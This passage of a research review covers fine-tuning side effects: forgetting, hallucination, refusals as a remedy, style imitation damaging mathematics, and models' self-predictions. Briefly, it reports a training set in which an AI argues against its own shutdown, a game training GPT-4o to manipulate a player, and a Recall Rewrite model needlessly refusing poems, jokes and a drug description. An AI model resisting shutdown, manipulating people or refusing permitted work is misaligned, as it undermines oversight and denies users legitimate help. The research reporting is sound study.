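The penalty compares the teacher's and the student's predictions at every token of the training text, and λ sets its weight (1 in the main experiments). Neither model generates text, unlike in on-policy distillation or methods that show the teacher a demonstration in its prompt. The student still learns from text someone else wrote but has to keep most of its other predictions unchanged.

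| Training of Qwen 2.5-1.5B | New facts learned (%) | Old facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| SFT with a penalty on moving the weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention weights only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8 |

Self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, with almost no effect on learning. In two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it preserved about 95 per cent of old facts, while ordinary SFT preserved 85 or 86 per cent.

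Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less, so smaller weight changes in general can't be the reason. The choice between plausible answers seems to matter more. In the experiment with 10,000 invented names, the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and the loss was still only about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10, the same as for ordinary SFT.

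Training only a model's attention weights suits cases where the model should learn a task but no new facts. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When only the attention weights were trained, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. This method may work less well in larger models. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train just one component of the attention block.

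The damage was smaller with realistic data. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested it on 229 facts it already knew well. With ordinary SFT, accuracy ended only 2.6 points (about six questions) below where it started, though 7.4 points below the best that any run reached at any stage. Accuracy rose 3.1 points with self-distillation and 4.3 points with attention-only training. Answer quality improved with all three methods, but least with attention-only training.

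Removing unknown facts from the data and training only on highly known ones cut the model's accuracy on weakly known questions from about 15 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent. Ordinary SFT on the full mixture left it at about 14 per cent. The earlier study got better results from maybe-known facts, and together these findings suggest that a training set can be too easy.

### Testing every claim before training on it

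An ordinary chat answer is harder to label as known or unknown than a quiz fact because it contains many claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) developed Recall Rewrite, which edits such answers until they contain only what the model can recall. They applied it to 3,468 volunteer-written conversation openings from the OASST1 collection and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the results.

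A second model, GPT-5 mini, breaks each human answer into claims and marks those that need factual knowledge. For each marked claim, it writes five questions that don't depend on the conversation. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. This rule requires two supporting questions in case one gives the answer away, and it allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several good answers. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

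Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims, about a fifth, and many of them were true. In one answer, a person correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. In all ten attempts, the base model gave 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method deleted the correct figure because it is meant to avoid teaching the model to produce claims it can't recall.

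Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of preparing the same data. When a question calls for facts, FLAME (2024) replaces the human answer with one the base model wrote. UNIT (2025) keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, another method by Becker and colleagues, starts from the base model's answer and removes whatever Wikipedia doesn't support.

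The trained models were asked for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, from drugs to buildings. An automatic fact-checker split each response into claims and looked for evidence about each one. Here a hallucination is any claim that the fact-checker judges false, whether or not the base model had the correct information.

| Training data | Biographies refused, of 500 | True claims in biographies | Share of claims true, biographies (%) | FActScore, biographies | Share of claims true, other subjects (%) |
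|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 73.0 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 84.2 |

FLAME replaces the outside text with the model's own, and it failed. A base model's text also contains false claims, and training on them doesn't make the model more truthful. UNIT, which keeps the human wording where it can, did better. This evidence suggests that whether the model has learned the facts in an answer matters more than who wrote it.

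### What the refusals bought and what they cost

Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4 greatly overstates the accuracy of the model's biographies, because the metric averages the share of true claims per response and counts a refusal as 100 per cent true. The model refused 252 times, so the 248 biographies it wrote must have averaged only about 52.

The share of true claims rose from 36 per cent with the model trained on human answers to 56 per cent with the Recall Rewrite model, partly because the Recall Rewrite model left out the people who were hardest to describe. For the 248 people whom both models described, the model trained on human answers gave an average of 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so 49 per cent were true. The Recall Rewrite model gave 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, so 56 per cent were true. About 13 of the 20 points therefore came from the choice of whom to describe,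 and about 8 from more accurate descriptions.

The model's refusals to describe people were mostly justified. In 224 of 252 cases, fewer than 40 per cent of the other model's claims about the person were true. One such person was Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the other model had described as a Swedish singer. The refusals were less accurate on other subjects. For example, the model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although all 21 of the other model's claims about it were true.

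The model also refused requests that needed no facts. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. GPT-5 mini had turned 302 of the training answers into refusals, though it had removed no claims from seven of these, including the answer to a logic puzzle. Apart from refusals, the model did about as well on this test as the one trained on human answers, and its average over four general benchmarks was only 0.9 points lower.

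When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 refusals in the training data, the model refused to write 66 biographies and its FActScore fell to 49.7. The share of true claims was 43.9 per cent, slightly below UNIT's. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore depends on the number of refusals in its training data.

But refusals alone were not enough. In their most informative experiment, the researchers trained three models on the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers, varying only the factual claims in those answers.

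| Known claims among the factual claims | Biographies refused, of 500 | Share of claims true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse widely. This closely resembles the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, where "I don't know" was useful only if it appeared on the unfamiliar questions. If the ordinary answers also contain facts unfamiliar to the model, it can no longer learn from the refusals where its knowledge ends.

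The models with 50 and 0 per cent known claims were almost the same, so the effect was not gradual. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last. This experiment used one model and one dataset, so nobody yet knows how few unknown claims it takes to have this effect.

Later training can restore some caution. The published SFT version of OLMo 3 7B refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies. It refused 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of true claims rose from 30.7 to 51.8 per cent.

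### Forgetting or guessing?

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause of these hallucinations, and they doubt that models hallucinate from learning to imitate guessing. Becker and colleagues conclude that training a model on claims beyond its knowledge drives it to hallucinate and encourages it to guess. Both groups blame unfamiliar facts in the training data but disagree about how those facts cause hallucinations, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

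The main test by Kaplan and colleagues contained only questions the model had consistently answered correctly. A model that had learned to make things up only when it lacked an answer would have answered them all correctly. The test can therefore provide evidence against a general habit of careless answering, but it can't detect the behaviour Schulman described, which concerns facts the model never had.

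In the biographies, by contrast, the base model had little to forget about many of the people. Forgetting could still have contributed, because fact-checking can't show whether a false statement came from forgetting or invention. But if Recall Rewrite had worked mainly by protecting old knowledge, its model should have stated more true facts about the same people. It stated fewer, 10.3 against 14.7, while the number of false ones fell by almost half. This looks more like the result of less guessing, although shorter answers could have left out some facts the model had retained.

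One of the exceptions was a question about Monocle3, which is software for analysing genetic data from single cells. The Recall Rewrite model described it correctly, but the model trained on human answers described it as a device for stimulating the brain. The base model must have had at least some of this knowledge, so the model trained on human answers had either lost it or failed to use it.

Imitation could also explain why training on names did more damage than training on identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing should have done equal damage, because both kinds of training contained equally many unfamiliar answers. But a model can learn to guess in some situations and not others, as it did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. A string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like a city name, so a habit learned from such strings might never affect the model's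 answers about Milan. A guessing habit that spreads only to similar questions would therefore produce the same pattern as interference. The shifts in the model's representations are better evidence for interference, but they too concern only facts it already knew.

An older result is just as hard to assign to one cause. Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. Training on answers the model didn't know to questions like "Where is X located?" lowered its accuracy on questions like "Who founded Y?" by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question in the training data. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge. But interference could also spread from one kind of question to another if the names in them have similar keys. It would probably be weaker on kinds that were not in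 the training data, which would fit the smaller drop in accuracy.

A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) cites 2024 work by Ghosal and colleagues on training with facts that a model had stored only weakly. Such training could make the model neglect the name in the question and give a plausible generic answer, even when it had stored the right one. Kaplan and colleagues likewise allow that some facts in their experiments may have become harder to recall without disappearing.

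The two remedies therefore address different problems. Self-distillation can keep a model answering correctly that Milan is in Italy, but every quiz example in that study had an answer, so nothing in it would teach a model to decline to describe an unfamiliar archer. Recall Rewrite can teach a model to decline, but the model then gives less detail and refuses some questions needlessly. To separate the causes, researchers could repeat the experiment with names and identifiers and also ask about real towns that were unfamiliar to the model from the start, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. If training on identifiers preserved the model's answers about familiar cities but made it more likely to invent a country for an unfamiliar town, both explanations would be right, each for a different kind of question.

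## What skills does a model lose when it learns another author's style?

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the facts in the training text. In May 2026, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues reported on LessWrong that some models became much worse at mathematics after learning to imitate another model's answers to everyday requests. The pirate experiment comes from the same study.

### Everyday answers and competition mathematics

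The student models included Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each student trained with LoRA on one teacher's answers to the Alpaca prompts, then took four tests of 200 questions each. MATH-500 and a harder set of Olympiad problems tested mathematics. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

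Most students kept their MMLU and IFEval scores. Mathematics scores fell a lot for some pairings of student and teacher and much less for others. Within MATH-500, scores fell most on the harder problems. With 200 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between pairings mean little. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

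The results could reflect either damage to long reasoning or slight damage everywhere, because a competition problem takes a long chain of reasoning and an MMLU answer takes a single token. If the error rate per step rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and the model never recovered from an error, its success on 100-step solutions would fall from 90 to 61 per cent, while its score on one-step answers would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

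### A weak teacher, surprising text or noisy weights

A student can get worse even when its teacher is stronger. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are stronger than the Qwen students, but training on their answers still lowered Qwen's scores. Prasanna and colleagues also plotted the students' losses against the gap in ability between student and teacher. The fitted line predicted a substantial loss when the two were equally able, and reached zero only where the teacher was 13 points better. A weak teacher may still make the loss worse, because the student might imitate its poor mathematics if chat answers carry enough signs of the teacher's ability. Most of the trend came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and whose answers tended to damage other students. Without them, the correlation was 0.389.

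Other groups have found the same problem in models that reason before answering. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) attributed it first to poor teacher answers, easy prompts and possible leaks of test questions, and only later to a mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's. *Weasel* (2026), which trains models to operate websites, reports that training on another model's reasoning sometimes made a model perform worse than it had before.

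Across the pairings, how much skill a student lost correlated only weakly with how unlikely the teacher's text was under the student model, even though unlikely tokens produce the largest corrections. Prasanna and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers. The lists were less likely under the student models than chat answers were, but they caused much less damage.

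The number test is less decisive than it looks. A model is uncertain about the next number in an arbitrary list, whereas training on an unlikely word in a chat answer often overwrites a strong preference. According to Li and colleagues, overwriting a strong preference is more harmful. Number lists also have little in common with the prose of a mathematical solution, so what a model learns from them may not affect its solutions.

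A third possibility is that training on another author's text disturbs the weights more or less at random. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own examples, labeled "mode A", and the teacher's, labeled "mode B". They ran the mathematics tests with each label in the system prompt. Scores fell only in mode B, whereas random damage should have lowered them in both.

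The weights therefore still held the skill, but the student failed to use it in the teacher's mode. However, mode A also gave the student practice on its own answers, which can repair damage. The experiment shows that training can confine the loss to one context, but it can't rule out some general damage in ordinary training, where nothing labels the teacher's text. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA produced the same separation in the Qwen students, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes. Its answers may be hard to tell apart from those of its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, but that doesn't explain why the separation failed only with full training.

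### A way of working the model has not practised

Prasanna and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the student takes on a style of reasoning that it uses badly. By style they mean a model's habits in solving problems, including its phrases, order of steps, checks and notation. Qwen models, for example, set out their mathematics with formatted formulas and headings, and often do the same in everyday answers. They stopped doing this after training on Llama-3.1-8B's plainer answers. Reinforcement learning had trained them to solve problems in their own style, so they had little practice in any other.

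The researchers describe their pieces of evidence as individually weak. The strongest is that damaged students usually regained most of their mathematics score after training on a small number of everyday answers they had written before seeing the teacher's text. So few chat answers can't teach a model competition mathematics, which means most of the skill must have survived. But this training also moves a student's predictions back towards the original model's in every other respect, so recovery alone doesn't show that the change in style caused the loss.

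De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether adding any chat answers would help the model recover its skills. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus reflects on impermanence, together with 2,956 answers to unrelated general prompts. The model scored 71.7 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when Qwen had written the general answers, and 38.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet had written them. This was a single run with one alternative author, but it makes it unlikely that practice on general prompts explains the recovery.

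Prasanna and colleagues also restored performance without further training by starting a damaged Qwen's solution with text from the original Qwen. These openings might help simply because they contain part of the solution, so as a control, they also gave them to Llama models, which improved much more slowly. That supports the style explanation, though Llama models are also weaker at mathematics and may be less able to build on a good start.

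In another experiment, they used Qwen3 models that can either answer directly or reason first. They trained these models on another author's direct answers and turned reasoning on only for testing. The models kept their mathematical ability, as we would expect if the loss comes from imitating someone else's reasoning. But leaving reasoning out of the training data is not always safe. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines small reasoning models that stop producing valid reasoning during this kind of fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy also warn that the wrong format setting can train a model to leave its reasoning block empty.

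The researchers also tried putting ten of the teacher's answers in the system prompt during training and removing them for the test. The student can then take the style from the prompt, so matching the teacher requires less change to the student's default style. This reduced the loss of skills in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek, but helped Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B much less. Ten answers from a model other than the teacher never helped.

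Students that trained on pirate-style answers they had written themselves lost little or nothing, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. Strange vocabulary is therefore not enough to damage reasoning. The answers probably kept the students' usual order of steps and checks. If that is why the students lost so little, the harm comes from changing how a model works through a problem, and its tone matters little. Nobody has yet varied tone and problem-solving approach separately.

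A borrowed habit may also be harmful in itself. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares training on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and by GPT-OSS-120B. The base version of Qwen3-8B picked up DeepSeek-R1's tendency to branch off into new approaches, which may have kept it from reaching correct solutions. A base model has much less of an established style to lose, so the unfamiliarity of the new style seems a poor explanation here.

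### Unfinished answers and incomplete recovery

Some of the loss came from students solving problems less often, though they still could. Prasanna and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, before and after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The gap narrowed with more attempts but never closed. Reinforcement learning on the Olympiad problems restored only some students. After full training, the Qwen students regained all their performance from their own earlier answers, but Llama-3.3-70B remained partly damaged.

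De la Fuente and Conmy found that Qwen3-32B's GPQA score fell from about 70 to 50.5 per cent after full training on the Claude answers about impermanence. The model gave a final answer to only 71 per cent of the questions, compared with 98 per cent before. Allowing longer responses would not have helped much, because when the model did answer, it answered early.

The training damaged both the model's reasoning and its ability to reach a conclusion. The trained model was right on about 71 per cent of the questions it finished, the same share as the original model. But those tended to be the easier questions, and the original scored higher on them.

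### The same content from different writers

A teacher's answers differ from a student's in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy reduced the differences in content by starting every version of a training set from the same GPT-4.1 drafts. They used two sets, one that expressed concern for animals and one in which an AI argued against its own shutdown. They then had different models rewrite the drafts and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version.

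| Who rewrote the drafts | GPQA score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.7 to 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student | 67.2 and 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 and 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 to 60.4 |

Training on text from a larger model in the student's own family did as little damage as training on the student's own text, so the damage depended on how closely the text resembled the student's, whoever wrote it. The sources' ranking by damage also matched their ranking by the student's NLL, so surprise may matter after all. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the text least like the student's was also the most surprising to it.

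The losses were also less general than the GPQA scores suggest. In the animal-welfare experiment, scores on 400 MMLU questions did not clearly differ between the versions, as in the earlier study. On 400 MATH questions, training lowered the student's score by a similar amount whoever had done the rewriting. This conflicts with Prasanna and colleagues, who found large losses in mathematics that depended on the teacher, though those losses also varied a great deal between students.

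A more direct test of surprise trained Qwen3-32B on the Claude answers but left out the loss on the 5 per cent of tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability. With LoRA, this raised its GPQA score from 48.0 to 63.3 per cent, about two thirds of the way back to the original. With full training, it recovered less than a third of the drop. A small share of very surprising tokens can therefore cause much of the damage. But these tokens are also probably where Claude's style differs most from Qwen's, so the style explanation would also account for this result.

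### How far the model has moved

Neural networks can lose earlier skills during later training, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. The researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5-3B with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with hardly any loss elsewhere. Models trained with SFT could match RL on the new task only by losing other skills, and the trade-off was just as bad in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues) also found that RL did less damage than SFT when both used the same mathematics problems.

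Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt from the new task, y is a possible answer, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities before and after training. This is the KL divergence from the original model. Measuring it requires no examples of the skills the model might lose.

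To study forgetting with little compute, researchers trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost.

Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 0.12 and each odd digit 0.08, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. One way to reach 99 per cent is to raise every even digit to 0.198 and lower every odd digit to 0.002, which moves the network 1.18 nats from the original. Another is to put 0.98 on the digit 0, 0.0025 on each other even digit and 0.002 on each odd digit, which moves it 3.08 nats. SFT with "0" as the label for every even digit pushes the network towards the second solution. RL rewards any even digit, so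 the network can stay closer to where it started.

In this experiment, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. The researchers then calculated which correct labels would move the small network least. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT is not harmful in itself.

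Two features of RL could explain why it kept the model close to the original. RL samples fresh answers from the current model, and it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT never does. Comparing four training methods on the chemistry task separated the effects of these features.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Pushes wrong answers down? | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Another model | No | Larger losses |
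| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Larger losses |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Mostly kept |
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Mostly kept |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples throughout training. It preserved other skills about as well as GRPO, a standard RL method that also trains on wrong answers, so the benefit came from the fresh samples rather than from the wrong answers.

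There is a mathematical reason for this. Keeping only a model's correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged, gives the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. For a model that is right 48 per cent of the time, the distance is −ln 0.48, or 0.73 nats. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the formula above, but that direction also predicted forgetting well in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why moving far from the original distribution on one task damages performance on another.

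### When a model's own answers cause forgetting

Chen and colleagues found that a model can lose skills even when it is trained on answers sampled from its original version, so closeness to the original is not enough to prevent the loss. They trained small models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and measured the average drop in performance on the remaining tasks, which also included mathematics and safety tests. Every SFT answer was correct, whether it came from the original version of the model or from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the drop in percentage points, with the KL divergence from the original model in brackets.

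| Model and new task | Original model's answers | Llama-3.3-70B's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
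| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

In three of the six cases, a model lost more from training on its own old answers than on another model's. KL divergence correctly separates RL from SFT every time, but between the two kinds of SFT, the larger divergence goes with the larger loss in only two cases. Qwen lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 71. The overall correlation between divergence and loss was 0.52, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship is still poorly understood. Differences can add up over a long answer, so divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, but that doesn't explain why a larger divergence sometimes goes with a smaller loss on the same task.

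SFT could severely damage a model's ability to chat. The original Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4 in 41.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. It won none after SFT on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the arithmetic game, but 42.0 per cent after RL on the same game. Nothing in the arithmetic answers conflicted with its ability to chat, so perhaps the model had learned to treat every request like an arithmetic problem.

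Regenerating the answers at each pass prevented most of this forgetting, and the models still matched ordinary SFT on the new task. A smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model didn't learn the new task as well, even with more passes. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off from smaller learning rates when training models for specialised fields.

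These results seem to conflict with those of Prasanna and colleagues, whose students recovered their skills by training on their own earlier answers. But those students had already lost skills that training could restore, whereas an intact model has none to recover. The prompts also differed. Everyday requests exercise many of a model's habits, whereas Chen and colleagues used thousands of prompts from one task and kept only the correct answers. Xie and colleagues found gains from training a model on its own correct solutions, but they tested it on the same seven tasks it had trained on, so their results don't resolve the conflict.

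Training repeatedly on the same answers probably contributes too. Suppose a model phrases a correct answer in two ways, equally often, and only one of them is in a fixed training set. Every pass makes that phrasing more likely and the other less likely. If the model writes new answers as it trains, both phrasings keep appearing and their effects cancel out.

Even training a model on a broad, unselected sample of its own text can cause harm. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes SFT of Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a wide range of chat prompts. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The report suggests that this happens because each batch of samples differs slightly by chance from the model's true probabilities. Training on a batch therefore changes the model a little, which leaves the remaining answers slightly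 off-policy. Still, a model's own text did less harm than text from a closely related model. When the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, mixing in the model's own chat answers preserved its chat skills better than mixing in Qwen3-32B's.

A model can also get worse while learning from text it has just written, if the targets pull it towards a different way of answering. Results are mixed for on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports much less forgetting than with SFT. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), however, a method of this kind caused much more forgetting than GRPO, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that such distillation made reasoning models worse.

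### Surprise, distance or style

Average surprise explains these losses least well. It ranked the rewritten answers correctly, but number lists were surprising and did little harm, and pirate talk must have been surprising too. The masking experiment suggests a narrower version of the idea, in which the damage comes from the tokens that overwrite a strong and useful habit, and averaging over a whole answer hides them.

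Distance is better at explaining why RL forgets less than SFT. But it measures how much training has changed a model, so researchers can't calculate it from a dataset before training. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A model that has learned to answer everyday requests as a pirate must be far from the original model on those requests, yet it could still do mathematics.

In the off-model study, the losses were in long reasoning, occurred in only one mode, and could mostly be reversed with a few of the student's own answers. Style best explains this pattern, but nobody has measured it independently of the losses. Because "style" covers phrases, steps, checks and notation, it can fit almost any result after the fact.

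Style also can't explain why Chen and colleagues' models forgot so much after training on the models' own answers, which were already in their style. A model can apparently lose skills by adopting a way of working that suits it badly, or by narrowing towards a fixed set of answers, whoever wrote them.

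## Do a model's statements about itself keep up with its training?

Fine-tuning can change a model's skills, caution and habits. If someone then asks the model how it would act, its answer may describe the changed model, the earlier one, or neither. Training on text from another author may also teach the model to repeat statements that are true of that author but false of the model, such as "I can't look that up."

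### Knowing more than an outsider could

A model can produce true statements about itself without any special self-knowledge. For example, "I sometimes make mistakes" is true of every model. A stricter test is whether a model can predict or describe its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information.

Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model learns a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. A rote answer such as "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, even when it is correct.

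Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require introspection to be more reliable than any method that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because anyone else in the room could have read it too.

Their own test varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They were no more accurate than other models that read the same sentences, and none of the models did better than chance.

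### Predicting a changed answer

Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model sees a list of countries and has to say what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked for the next country. It must reply immediately, without first writing out that answer. Before training on such questions, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 of these questions, using its actual behaviour as the answer key. On tasks that were not in the training data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

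For comparison, they trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, and trained Llama on GPT-4o's. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

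Binder and colleagues next took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o's behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o now behaved differently, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. Its predictions had therefore partly kept up with the training, but nearly two thirds of them were wrong about the new behaviour. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with text by GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether it mattered that Claude wrote the answers.

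They suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation: it works out the start of its answer internally, then reads off the property it was asked about. If so, its predictions would update automatically, because the model keeps no separate description of itself that could go out of date. Self-simulation would also explain the ability's limits. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, perhaps because the answers are too long to work out in one step. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

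In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50, which made the training text very far off-policy. Afterwards the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on that question. But the researchers allowed only the 50 words as answers, and the model could have succeeded just by producing the word it now associated with the prompt.

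### Naming a tendency that nobody described

In other studies, researchers asked models about their general tendencies. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take $50 for certain or a 50 per cent probability of $100. The training answer was always the riskier option, but the data never included words like "risk" and "chance". When the researchers then asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the answer was "bold" 54 per cent of the time, "aggressive" 23 per cent and "reckless" 20 per cent. For a version trained on the safer options, the answer was always "cautious".

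Models were also tested indirectly, with instructions to answer in German if they were risk-seeking and in French if they were risk-averse. The trained models tended to choose the language that matched their training.

A second experiment used a game in which one player, the manipulator, tries to make the other say a secret word, such as "ring", without using it. GPT-4o played the manipulator to produce the training conversations, so, like the pirate answers, they were off-policy but not off-model. The researchers kept only games that didn't reveal the word. After training on the manipulator's side, GPT-4o could often pick out its goal and the secret word.

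This result shows that a model can describe a tendency after being trained only on examples of it. It doesn't meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, because anyone who read the training questions could work out that the model had learned to take risks.

However, the model trained on risky choices may not have been describing itself in particular. When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, it also tended to call her a risk-taker, though less strongly. The researchers largely fixed this by adding questions about other people to the training data, with GPT-4o's ordinary answers as targets. The fix also worked for people who were not in the added data.

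In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced similar self-descriptions with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, and reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect by adding a single vector to the model's internal activity. One shift towards boldness might therefore change both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself, without the descriptions being based on the choices. The same mechanism would also explain the case of Lucy.

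### Self-ratings as harmful behaviour comes and goes

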